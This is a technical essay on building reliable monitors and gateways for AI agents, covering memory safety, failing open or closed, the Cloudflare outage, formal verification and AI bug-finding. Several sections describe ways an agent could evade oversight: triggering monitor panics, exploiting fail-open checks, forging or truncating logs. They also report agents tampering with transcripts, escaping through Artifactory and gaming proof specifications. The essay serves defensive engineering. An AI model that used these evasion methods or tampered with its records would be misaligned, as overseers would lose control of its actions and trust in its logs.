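None of the 44 flaws listed was a memory error. If 7% of such flaws were memory errors and the flaws were independent, a list of 44 would contain none only about 4% of the time. The true share is therefore probably below 7%, which fits the earlier estimate that a service already written in Java would gain almost nothing from changing languages.

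But the advisories mainly cover JFrog's own code, and the software underneath it can introduce memory errors. JFrog's separate list of fixed vulnerabilities includes CVE-2025-24928, a buffer overflow in the C library libxml2. JFrog fixed it by upgrading the operating system files it packages with Artifactory.

Programmers could prevent many missing checks with a type that works like `ReportFile`. Every function that reads a repository would require a `ReadPermit` for it, which only the permission check could create. This would have caught at most the 14 cases of missing authorization. Java's types can express this rule about as well as Rust's, so Artifactory's developers wouldn't need to change languages. The permit would also have to name the exact repository, because permission to read a virtual repository doesn't imply permission to read everything in it.

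### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs to record every action that matters, and nobody should be able to change or delete its entries unnoticed. It also needs to work for as long as the agent runs, or someone needs to find out promptly when it fails.

Whether the log is complete depends mostly on where the monitor sits. The gateway can log every write that passes through it, but if the agent shares a folder with its sandbox and can run commands there, it can write files without going through the gateway. Completeness also depends on the order of steps. If the gateway writes a file and then logs the action, a crash in between leaves the action unlogged. Logging the intention first and the result afterwards avoids this, but leaves a few entries for actions that never happened.

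Memory safety protects the integrity of the record only against forgery through memory corruption. Its effect on continued operation is more awkward.

### When a safe stop switches off the monitor

A panic in Rust preserves memory safety by stopping the program before undefined behavior can occur. But it may also stop the oversight of an agent that is still running.

The cause can be trivial. Suppose a monitor shortens long commands before displaying them to a reviewer:

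```rust
let preview = if command.len() > 200 {
    &command[..200]
} else {
    command
};
```

This works in every test with plain English text. But in UTF-8 a letter such as é takes up two bytes, and Rust doesn't allow text to be cut in the middle of a character, so the monitor panics if an é occupies bytes 200 and 201 of a command. An agent might cause this panic by accident, and one that knew about the mistake could cause it at will. The fix is to cut at the nearest boundary between two characters. Go would have cut the letter in half, which would have garbled the preview but kept the monitor running.

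How much of a program an error stops also depends on the language. By default, a panic in Rust ends only the thread in which it occurs, unless that is the main thread. Uncaught errors in Java and Python behave similarly. A monitor may therefore lose the thread that reads the agent's actions while another thread keeps reporting that everything is fine. In Go, an unhandled panic ends the whole program, which is more disruptive but harder to overlook.

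### Failing open and failing closed

When the component that should check an action has stopped, the system can allow the action or refuse it. Allowing it is called failing open, and refusing it is called failing closed. In the gateway, the difference may be one word:

```rust
let verdict = monitor.check(&action).unwrap_or(Verdict::Allow);
```

If the monitor doesn't respond, `check` returns an error, and `unwrap_or` replaces the error with the value in brackets. If that value were `Verdict::Deny`, the gateway would fail closed. The compiler accepts either value, and nobody would notice the difference in normal operation.

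Failing open can look harmless if one thinks only of accidents. Suppose the monitor is out of action 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year:

| | The monitor fails at random | The agent can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 0.1% of actions go unchecked | Any action the agent chooses goes unchecked |
| Fail closed | The agent is idle for nine hours a year | The agent can halt its own work |

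If the agent can choose when the monitor fails, the 0.1% failure rate is irrelevant, because the agent can take the harmful action during a failure. Control software that assumes a hostile agent should therefore fail closed.

However, an agent that is halfway through moving a database, or that controls a cooling system, may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. For such tasks, the operator has to decide in advance how the agent should stop safely, such as by undoing the half-finished change or handing control to a simpler program.

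Artifactory has examples of both choices. One of the eight flaws credited to OpenAI, CVE-2026-66014, was an authentication check that failed open in installations with several servers, and JFrog fixed it in the July 27 release. The same release added an option that lets downloads continue when Curation, JFrog's service for blocking unwanted packages, is unavailable. An operator may reasonably choose this, since otherwise a fault in Curation would hold up every programmer in the company, but it's a poor choice for a server that also has to contain an agent.

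A monitor that only reads a log fails open, since the agent's actions don't wait for it. To prevent this, the operator can have the gateway refuse all actions unless the monitor has confirmed within the last 30 seconds that it is keeping up with the log. The confirmation should come from the thread that reads the log. Even then, an agent that takes ten actions a second could take 300 before the gateway stops it.

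### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on November 18, 2025 in which two programs received the same bad file and failed in different ways (Cloudflare, 2025).

One of Cloudflare's services scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the scores to block requests. The model that calculates the scores needs a file listing the features it uses, and Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes. That morning, engineers changed a database's permissions. As a result, the query that produces the file also returned entries from a second set of tables, and the file more than doubled in size.

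The proxies, which handled the traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features. They normally used about 60, but the faulty file had more than 200. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one written in Rust. The new proxy detected that the file was too large and produced an error, but its code called `unwrap`, which takes the value out of a `Result` and panics if it holds an error. Visitors to the affected websites saw an error page.

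The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many human visitors, while customers who didn't use them noticed nothing. Hackaday's *How One Uncaught Rust Exception Took Out Cloudflare* (2025) says the old code had apparently detected and handled the situation cleanly. That seems generous, since the old code gave every request a wrong score. It was also lucky for security that the default score was low. A high default would have let every bot through, and people might have taken much longer to notice.

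For a monitor, the old proxy's behaviour is in some ways more worrying than a crash, because a monitor that rates every action as harmless looks the same as one watching a well-behaved agent. Operators can test for this failure by regularly sending the monitor an action it should flag.

The panic did prevent something worse, because a C program without the size check might have written past the end of the reserved memory. But Rust did not require a panic here, and the programmers could have had the program keep using the previous file. Cloudflare's engineers eventually restored that file by hand, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the outage began. The gateway could likewise keep its last valid rules when a new set fails to load, but an agent whose permissions the operator had just withdrawn would then keep them for a while.

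Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, less than three weeks later. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) traces it to an equivalent unhandled error in the old proxy, which was written in Lua, and argues that the language made no difference. That is mostly right, though Rust makes it easier to find where such errors can occur. Programmers can search for `unwrap` or forbid it with an automatic check, while in Lua almost any access to a missing value can fail, and nothing in the code marks the risk. However, forbidding `unwrap` wouldn't have caught the shortened command, because cutting text can also cause a panic.

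According to the wiki, the actual bug is the lack of a fail-open path. This is reasonable for bot scores, since the worst result is that some bots get in for a few hours. It doesn't apply to software that controls access. Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed during the November outage, so people who were not already logged in got an error page and none of them reached the application behind the login.

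When a system fails closed, people are under pressure to bypass it. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers made Access and another service bypass the new proxy and use an older version. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for affected companies, including whether employees moved their work to personal devices and whether anyone set up new connections "just for now" that are still there. If a fragile monitor stops an operator's agents several times a week, the operator will probably be tempted to switch it off, so the monitor's reliability also affects safety.

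### When the monitor's code is not at fault

Cloudflare's outage came from a fault in a program that was running and had the right task. Better code, and to some extent a better language, can help with such faults. A monitor can also fail because nobody switched it on, because the agent can write to its records, or because it misclassifies what it reads.

OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on the workloads behind the July 2026 incident. The company estimates that, had it been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is for the version deployed by the time of the report, and an earlier version might have been slower. No improvement to the monitor's code would have helped on machines where it wasn't installed. A simple remedy is to compare the list of running agents with the list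 of monitored ones, and that check can be written in any language.

An agent that can write to its own record can mislead a monitor that works perfectly. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined transcripts and found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of them. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but then anyone who investigates an incident has to know which copy to trust.

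A much simpler attack could forge entries in the gateway's log. Unix allows line breaks in file names, so if the gateway writes one line of plain text per action, an agent can choose a file name that contains a line break followed by what looks like an entry for an action that never took place. Memory safety doesn't prevent this, because every write stays within its buffer. The fix is to store entries in a format such as JSON, where a line break inside a name can't be mistaken for the end of an entry.

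To make later changes visible, programmers can link the entries with a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each entry mᵢ gets the fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ),

which also depends on the fingerprint before it. Changing one old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. This alone doesn't stop an agent that can rewrite the whole log, since it can recalculate them all, or one that simply cuts off the last few entries. The gateway has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to another machine that the agent can't write to. Sending the entries themselves is better still, because a fingerprint can reveal that something is missing but can't restore it.

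A complete and genuine record is of little use if its reader draws the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on June 27 and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to search the transcripts for tampering and found that the model had missed some cases. A compiler could not have found either error, and the record may have contained everything a better reader would have needed to avoid them.

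OpenAI's remedies for this mostly concern staff and deadlines. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert, which would make the human part of the monitoring fail closed too.

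## Can formal proof close the gap that the language leaves?

Formal proof can rule out logic errors as well as memory errors, but only errors that violate a precisely stated property, and only in the code that the proof covers. In April 2026, the developers of Wasmtime, a sandbox written in Rust, fixed a critical flaw in rules that researchers had formally verified. The proof was correct, but it applied to an older version of the rules.

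### What a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. A test tries one input, while a proof covers all of them. Most specifications have roughly this form:

For every input x that satisfies condition A, the result f(x) satisfies condition B.

Ten AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved theorems about it in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of the main theorems: compressing any data shorter than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. No amount of testing could establish that. But the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that compression makes the data smaller, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't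 cover compressed files from other sources, such as an attacker.

Nobody has to trust the author of a proof, because a small program checks every step. For this reason Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Even so, a program with a valid proof can cause harm for any of four reasons:

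- The specification is wrong, so the program does what it requires and the harm happens anyway.
- The proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the program, and the real code differs from it.
- The fault is in unproved code around the proved part.
- The tools, the processor or the memory don't work as the proof assumes.

### Writing down the gateway's rule

The rule for the gateway between an agent and a company's files is easy to state in English: the agent may write only inside its folder. A specification has to define "inside", and the obvious definitions don't work. Each row of the table gives a stricter version of the rule and a situation that satisfies it but still lets the agent affect the payroll.

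| Every write by the gateway… | Situation that defeats the intent |
|---|---|
| goes to a path that begins with `/work/reports/` | `/work/reports/q3` is a link to the payroll folder |
| goes to a path that led into the folder when the gateway checked it | The agent swaps in the link after the check |
| changes a file that the gateway reached from the folder without following a link | An administrator has mounted the payroll folder at `/work/reports/shared` |
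| does the same without entering a mounted folder | A nightly job imports every file in `/work/reports/outbox` into the payroll system |

Mounting makes a folder appear in a second place without any link, so `NOFOLLOW` doesn't stop it. Linux offers a stricter call, `openat2`, that can refuse to cross into a mounted folder. But no rule about files will help with the nightly job, because the gateway writes where it should. The operator has to know what other programs do with the result.

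The English rule also restricts the agent, but all four versions restrict only the gateway, so they still hold when an agent writes to the shared folder from its own sandbox. A gateway that refuses every request would also satisfy them, so the specification needs a second part requiring that a permitted request leave exactly the agent's text in the file.

To prove any of this, the programmers also need a model of the file system. Suppose they assume that no other program changes anything while the gateway runs. Then the earlier `save` function, which checks a path and then writes to it, satisfies the third version as long as nobody has mounted anything inside the folder, because the resolved path contains no links and no other program can add one before the write. The proof would be valid, but the real function would still have a race between the check and the write.

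If the model instead lets other programs rename files between any two calls, the proof fails at the step from `canonicalize` to `fs::write`. The version with open handles is much more likely to pass, although the model would also have to cover someone moving an open folder. The assumption that no other program renames files between calls may be a single line in a long proof, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

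### Twenty person-years for a small kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C. A microkernel is a very small operating-system kernel that leaves file systems, networking and most drivers to ordinary programs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes seL4's proof as one of functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what the specification requires for every input. This rules out buffer overflows and uses after free, even though C does not prevent them, as well as any logic error that would violate the specification.

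*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C. Assuming 220 working days a year, the team proved about two lines of C per person per day. At that rate, one person would need around five months to prove the gateway's 200 lines, and the Linux kernel's 35 million lines would take about 80,000 person-years.

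Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the seL4 proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, after testing had found 16. But the original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Later work extended it to the compiled program on some processors, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) links to news of a security proof for 64-bit ARM processors. The proof still doesn't cover drivers and file systems, which run outside the kernel. An operator who runs an agent on seL4 needs them, and most have no proofs of their own.

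### Cedar: a proved model next to a tested program

Amazon's authorization language Cedar is closer to what the gateway needs. An operator writes policies that permit or forbid actions, and an engine written in Rust decides each request. Amazon's engineers also wrote a much shorter version of the engine in Lean and proved, among other things, that this version refuses any request that no policy permits and that a policy forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it.

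These proofs cover the Lean version, not the Rust version that customers run. To check that the two agree, the engineers run both on huge numbers of randomly generated policies and requests and compare the answers. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks policies for mistakes, and that random testing found 21 more across the system.

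Cedar's proofs would not have prevented most of the authorization failures seen in Artifactory, because they don't cover requests that never reach the engine or mistakes about who is asking. The engine also applies a badly chosen policy exactly as written.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

Formal proofs have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries all take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so they already had small test programs that each pass arbitrary data to one part of a library.

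Claude turned the expectations behind these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the compiled test program must exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The project proved this for 239 test programs in a few weeks, and the checker for Rocq, another proof language, accepted the proofs.

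Safe Rust rules out memory corruption but allows a panic, whereas these proofs rule out both for the inputs they cover. Owners of old C code can also get this guarantee without a rewrite. According to OpenNET, the work uncovered hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Claude patched some of the libraries before proving them, so the guarantee there applies only to the patched code.

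The limits are considerable too. The property covers only crashes, so a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing satisfies it. For the zlib decompression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code agrees with the published standard. The proof also covers only the calls that the test program makes. If a test varied the bytes given to `collect_bytes` but always passed the correct length, its proof could be valid even though the function would corrupt memory when a caller passed a wrong length.

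The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a program with all its libraries built in. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that most users have x86 or ARM processors and load the verified libraries together with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. For these users, the proofs are strong evidence that the source code is free of certain errors, but they don't cover the program that runs on their machines.

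Leip works for the security firm Zellic, which is trying to extend such proofs to ordinary PCs. One difficulty is that glibc contains several hand-optimized versions of simple functions. Its routine for comparing text takes 316 instructions on the processor Zellic chose, while the simpler C library in Anthropic's project needs 14. Zellic has proved how a complete x86 program behaves from start to finish, but the proof assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that nothing outside interferes with the process. The proof also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the programmer's own code runs.

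Google DeepMind has proved a far more demanding kind of property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the mostly Rust reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs cover the unmodified code after compilation for ARM, so they don't rely on the Rust compiler. AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor.

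### How Wasmtime's verified rules let a flaw through

Wasmtime is a natural choice for running WebAssembly code that an AI has written. Few open-source projects take as much care. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the developers use unsafe Rust sparingly and test all of it with Miri, audit their dependencies with `cargo vet`, fuzz the main features continuously and include protections against Spectre. Researchers had also formally verified part of Wasmtime's main compiler, Cranelift.

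In the spring of 2026, a team from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego used language models to search Wasmtime for flaws. One set of AI agents looked for possible flaws, and the system then tried to reproduce each one. Within three weeks the team found 11 security issues, two of them critical, though it found nothing new in the last week. Those issues and one flaw that a user had reported led to 12 advisories on April 9, three times as many as in all of 2025.

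| Where the flaw was | Issues | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, a newer and faster-working compiler | 4 | Critical |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | Critical |
| Passing text between WebAssembly components | 3 | Moderate |
| Other parts of the runtime | 2 | Moderate |

Three of the 11 issues were panics that let a guest program stop the host. A monitor running in the same process might stop as well.

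More than half of the issues were in the compilers. A compiler written entirely in safe Rust can still produce unsafe machine code, because to Rust the machine code is only data:

```rust
fn emit(code: &mut Vec<u8>, instruction: u32) {
    code.extend_from_slice(&instruction.to_le_bytes());
}
```

This function adds one ARM instruction to the program that the compiler is building. If an earlier step chose the wrong instruction, the function still writes four valid bytes to a valid place, so Rust's checks don't catch the mistake. Wasmtime needs an unsafe block to run the finished code, and Rust's checks no longer apply once it runs. The block is justified on the grounds that the generated code accesses only the guest's memory, which depends on every line of the compiler. The earlier study of 70 memory bugs found that mistakes in safe code commonly take effect in unsafe code, and Wasmtime is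 an extreme case of this.

For many memory accesses, Wasmtime generates a bounds check followed by the access itself. In the critical Cranelift flaw, CVE-2026-34971, the check and the access could use different addresses. ARM processors can shift an index, add it to a base address and load the value there in one instruction, but only for certain shift amounts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) explains that the Cranelift rule for using this instruction tested the shift amount incorrectly, so it sometimes applied when it shouldn't have.

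For example, using invented numbers, a guest that owns 65,000 bytes might request byte 40,000. The check would calculate 40,000 and approve it, but the combined instruction would then load from 9,000,000, outside the guest's memory. A malicious guest could use this bug to read and write the host's memory. The bug resembles the gateway's race, except that nothing changes between the check and the use.

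The faulty rule was one of those that researchers had verified. Their method represents both sides of a rule as formulas and uses a solver to search for values on which they disagree. But the developers had changed the rules in version 32.0.0, about a year earlier, and nobody had updated the formal model. After the search found the flaw, the team updated the model and reran the verification, which flagged the same bug. Running it on each new version would have caught the error before release.

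The flaw was serious but affected few users. It required an ARM processor and a guest with 64-bit memory, and Julia's *Wasmtime* notes that hosts with the default Spectre protections weren't vulnerable. Those protections happened to prevent Cranelift from generating the faulty pattern. According to Red Hat, the other critical flaw affected only users who had chosen Winch instead of the default compiler.

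The other precautions had similar gaps. OSS-Fuzz has no ARM machines, so nobody was continuously fuzzing the compilers for ARM. The text fuzzer passed only valid text between components, and the Bytecode Alliance concedes that testing with invalid text might have found all three of those flaws. The developers now plan to fill both gaps and repeat the verification automatically whenever someone changes a rule.

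cfallin, the user name of the Wasmtime developer Chris Fallin, had proposed a check that doesn't depend on the rules being right. Wasmtime would label every memory access with the region it may touch, and a separate step would check the labels after Cranelift had chosen the instructions. An error in a rule could then cause a failed compilation instead of an escape.

### Keeping the model and the program together

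Any separate model can become outdated, as Wasmtime's did. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this because they describe the actual instructions, but someone has to repeat the proof for every new release. Amazon's comparison of two versions on randomly generated inputs is weaker but takes less work, and it reveals a difference as soon as an input triggers it.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) applied a similar method to the standard Python interpreter. AI agents copied its functions into Lean line by line and tested each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. By November they had completed 4,071 functions, with 16% of the interpreter copied, tested, proved and reviewed. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

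If a Python monitor only reads an agent's log, the agent probably can't trigger most of those 55 bugs. They are a greater concern for an operator who lets an agent run its own Python code and relies on the interpreter to confine it.

### Bugs in verified systems

The bugs people find in verified systems are mostly outside the proved part. One example is CompCert, a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale verification. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with randomly generated C programs. They found bugs in every compiler, but CompCert's were all in unproved parts, such as the one that reads the source code.

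Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems in 2017, in which several computers cooperate to store data. They found 16 bugs:

| Source of the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no errors in the proved protocols. In one system, the unproved code that packed requests into messages let a client inject extra commands. One of the tool bugs made a build tool report success when the prover had crashed, so code could pass as verified without being checked.

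*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes repeating the exercise on lean-zip in April 2026. An AI agent, given a copy of the code with the proofs deleted so that it did not know about them, ran over 105 million fuzzing attempts. It found no memory errors in the application code, but it did find a flaw in the part that reads archive headers, for which nobody had proved anything. That part tried to reserve as much memory as a header stated, without checking the size, which could stop the program. The fix is to compare the stated size with the size of the file.

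The agent also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and affects far more programs than lean-zip. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the size for its own use. If the requested size is close to the largest possible number, the sum wraps around to a small one, and the runtime allocates a tiny buffer that the program treats as enormous. Every version of Lean up to that point had the flaw, and a fix was under review. The theorems about lean-zip remained valid because they assume that the runtime works correctly.

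In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) rightly wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties they have proved. "Cranelift is verified" suggests that the compiler is correct, but the proof covered only one stage of an older version. Another example is SP1, a virtual machine whose results anyone can check mathematically. Its developers announced in October 2025 that they would verify its core components in Lean, and Gunton later described gaps that people had found in that verification.

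A more precise claim can also prevent misplaced confidence in code already known to be fragile. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a proof about Binder, the Linux driver whose Rust version had a race in its linked lists. The proof shows that, whatever bytes a program sends, the code that decodes them returns either a valid object or an error and never panics. This rules out one way for a hostile program to stop the driver. But the proof doesn't cover the linked lists, so someone who heard only that "Binder is verified" could wrongly conclude that they had been verified too.

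### When an AI also writes the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, collect several studies that suggest caution about leaving that to an AI as well. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. The formal models that leading AIs wrote were almost always free of syntax errors, but scored only about 46% for agreement with the code.

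A subtler failure occurs when a theorem's condition can never be met. In one test, an AI had to formalize a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI quietly declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In formal logic, an if-then claim is true when its condition never holds, so a checker will accept a proof of this one.

The gateway's specification could have the same problem. An AI might add the condition "provided that the folder contains no links", perhaps because the proof fails without it. The proof would then guarantee no protection once an agent creates a link, even though the condition sounds harmless. An AI rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to add such conditions.

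Google DeepMind's system guards against this by separating the tasks. People help write and approve the specification, and the agents that search for proofs can't change it. But someone still has to read the 26,000 trusted lines, and a mistake there would affect every proof that relies on them. For the gateway, the specification and the file-system model might well be longer than the program.

The gateway's programmers can also test a specification before they rely on it, by trying to prove that code they know to be wrong satisfies it. They already have two examples, the path check that compares only the beginning of a path and the `save` function with the race. If the proof succeeds for either one, the specification or the model is wrong, and the programmers can find the fault before an agent does.

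## Does AI that finds bugs make memory safety matter more or less?

AI that finds bugs makes memory safety matter more for C and C++ code that attackers can reach, because memory errors are the flaws that AI can find and confirm most easily. In software that is already memory-safe, AI finds logic errors instead, and the gap in difficulty is narrowing with the newest models. The extra value of memory safety is therefore probably temporary, except where a language removes memory errors from a component completely.

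### Why memory errors suit an automatic search

A model may report a bug that doesn't exist, so someone has to check every report. For memory errors, a tool can do most of the checking. The model writes an input and runs the program on it with AddressSanitizer, which shows immediately whether the input caused an invalid access. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason they mainly looked for memory errors when they tested Mythos Preview in April 2026.

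They put a project in a container without internet access and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

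A separate benchmark ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on five tiers of severity. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and a handful in the next two. It reached the top tier, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. The earlier model Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one above them.

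A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst flaw let anyone on the network crash the machine. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recalls committing the faulty code in November 1998. The code checked the end of a range of packet numbers but not the start. An absurd start value made two comparisons that should exclude each other both true, and the kernel wrote through a null pointer. Checking the start as well would have prevented this.

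Rust might not have prevented this crash. In safe Rust, the programmer has to decide what happens when the list the kernel was updating is empty. A programmer who believed the list could never be empty might well have written `unwrap`, and the machine would still have crashed.

No one has published results for later models on the same 7,000 entry points, but other measurements suggest that the ability has spread. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview became available to selected partners.

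As AI makes exploits easier to produce, some older defences for C also become weaker. Carlini and colleagues distinguish hard barriers from measures that only make an attack tedious, and expect the latter to lose much of their value against a model that can keep working through tedious steps. A bounds check in safe code is a hard barrier because it rejects any attempt to access the ninth byte of an eight-byte buffer, however many times an attacker tries.

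### More findings than anyone can fix

Finding flaws now takes much less effort than fixing them. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 projects by May 22. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 90.8%, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. Lbath and colleagues count 464 fixes by early November for 1,871 reports that a firm had reviewed first, and 165 fixes for 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent directly.

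Gaynor argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that teams in this position should remove whole classes of flaws rather than fix them one by one. Memory-safe languages do this for buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, has also seen the approach work on injection flaws, in an old program that had one in practically every database query. The team added a function that kept the query separate from its data, moved all queries to it, and added an automatic check that rejected any other way of running one. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two.

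That program was written in VBScript, where buffer overflows weren't the problem. The argument therefore supports memory-safe languages and any rule a machine can enforce, such as the gateway accepting only a `ReportFile`.

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences against AI-driven vulnerability research and rated it strong only for memory-safe languages. That grade deserves some caution because it rests on Android's falling share of memory errors, which is a weak measure by itself, and because nobody has tested any of the 15 defences against an AI attacker.

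### How well do models find logic errors?

Carlini and colleagues also report many logic errors, including ways to get past the login in web applications and a critical flaw in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass a certificate check. In their experience, Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it actually does. But a program with a logic error keeps running normally, so they could not use their nearly perfect method of confirming reports on these errors.

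The best comparison by type of flaw comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They collected 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models reviewed each change without hints about the flaw, and a model got credit only if it explained the cause correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight, judged the answers, including its own. When the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Opus 5.5's answers instead, the verdicts differed for only seven flaws.

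| Share of flaws found | Memory errors | Logic errors | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 73% | 52% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 62% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 70% | 43% | 27 |
| GPT-6 sol, its successor | 82% | 67% | 15 |

The models submitted explanations rather than inputs that crash the program, so memory errors seem to be easier to find even without the automatic signal of a crash. Part of the difference may come from the projects, because about a third of the logic errors were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, where the models did worst. Outside V8, every model still found a smaller share of the logic errors than of the memory errors, by 4 to 22 percentage points, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

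These figures roughly suggest that AI bug-finding makes memory safety matter slightly more. In a C program with 70 memory errors and 30 other flaws, an AI with the average success rates would find about 67 of the 100. If a memory-safe language prevented 97% of the memory errors, the same AI would find about 17, which is 75% fewer. The total number of flaws, found or not, would fall by 68%. The gap of about seven percentage points arises because AI is better at finding memory errors than other flaws. With GPT-6 sol's success rates the gap is four points, and it would disappear if models became equally good at finding both types.

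An agent attacking a live system also needs AddressSanitizer less than a researcher does. If it requests the salaries file and the gateway sends it, that confirms the attack worked. The agents that broke out through Artifactory, a Java server, had the same kind of signal, since they could see whether they had reached the internet. The gateway's programmers can create such a signal by putting a marked file in the payroll folder and raising an alarm whenever a test run reads or changes it. A model can then search for logic errors in the gateway almost as mechanically as for crashes.

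### What is left in memory-safe code

The memory errors that still occur in Rust may be harder for AI to find than those in C. *RustMizan* tested four models from early 2026 on 173 samples of Rust code, 95 of them with a known memory flaw. The models correctly judged whether a sample was vulnerable 56–65% of the time, while answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored 55%. One likely reason is that many of these flaws, like the one in `collect_bytes`, appear only when a caller misuses a function, so there is no single malicious input to try. But those models are already old, and Microsoft's FORGE Lab has since found such errors in Rust's standard library with AI's help.

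For JavaScript, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports that AI agents were weaker on missing resource limits, poor input checking and repeated path traversal flaws. The benchmark treats the findings of Snyk's own scanner as the correct answers, so the comparison favors the scanner, which scores 100% by design. The path traversal weakness still matters to anyone restricting access to a folder, because a model that reports one faulty path check may miss the same mistake in the next function.

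AI also seems worse at fixing the flaws that memory safety leaves. *Why LLMs Fail*, a March 2026 study of automatic security patches, found that 35% of the patches for permission flaws kept the program working but left it insecure, three times the overall rate. Such patches are the most awkward outcome because they pass ordinary tests. The models fixed 45% of infinite loops and none of the flaws in input validation.

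### How much does it help to have fewer flaws?

A simple model shows what a cheap search does to the value of removing flaws. Suppose that k flaws remain in a program and that one run of an AI search finds any given flaw with probability p. A flaw escapes one run with probability 1 − p. If all runs and flaws are independent, n runs find at least one flaw with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(kn).

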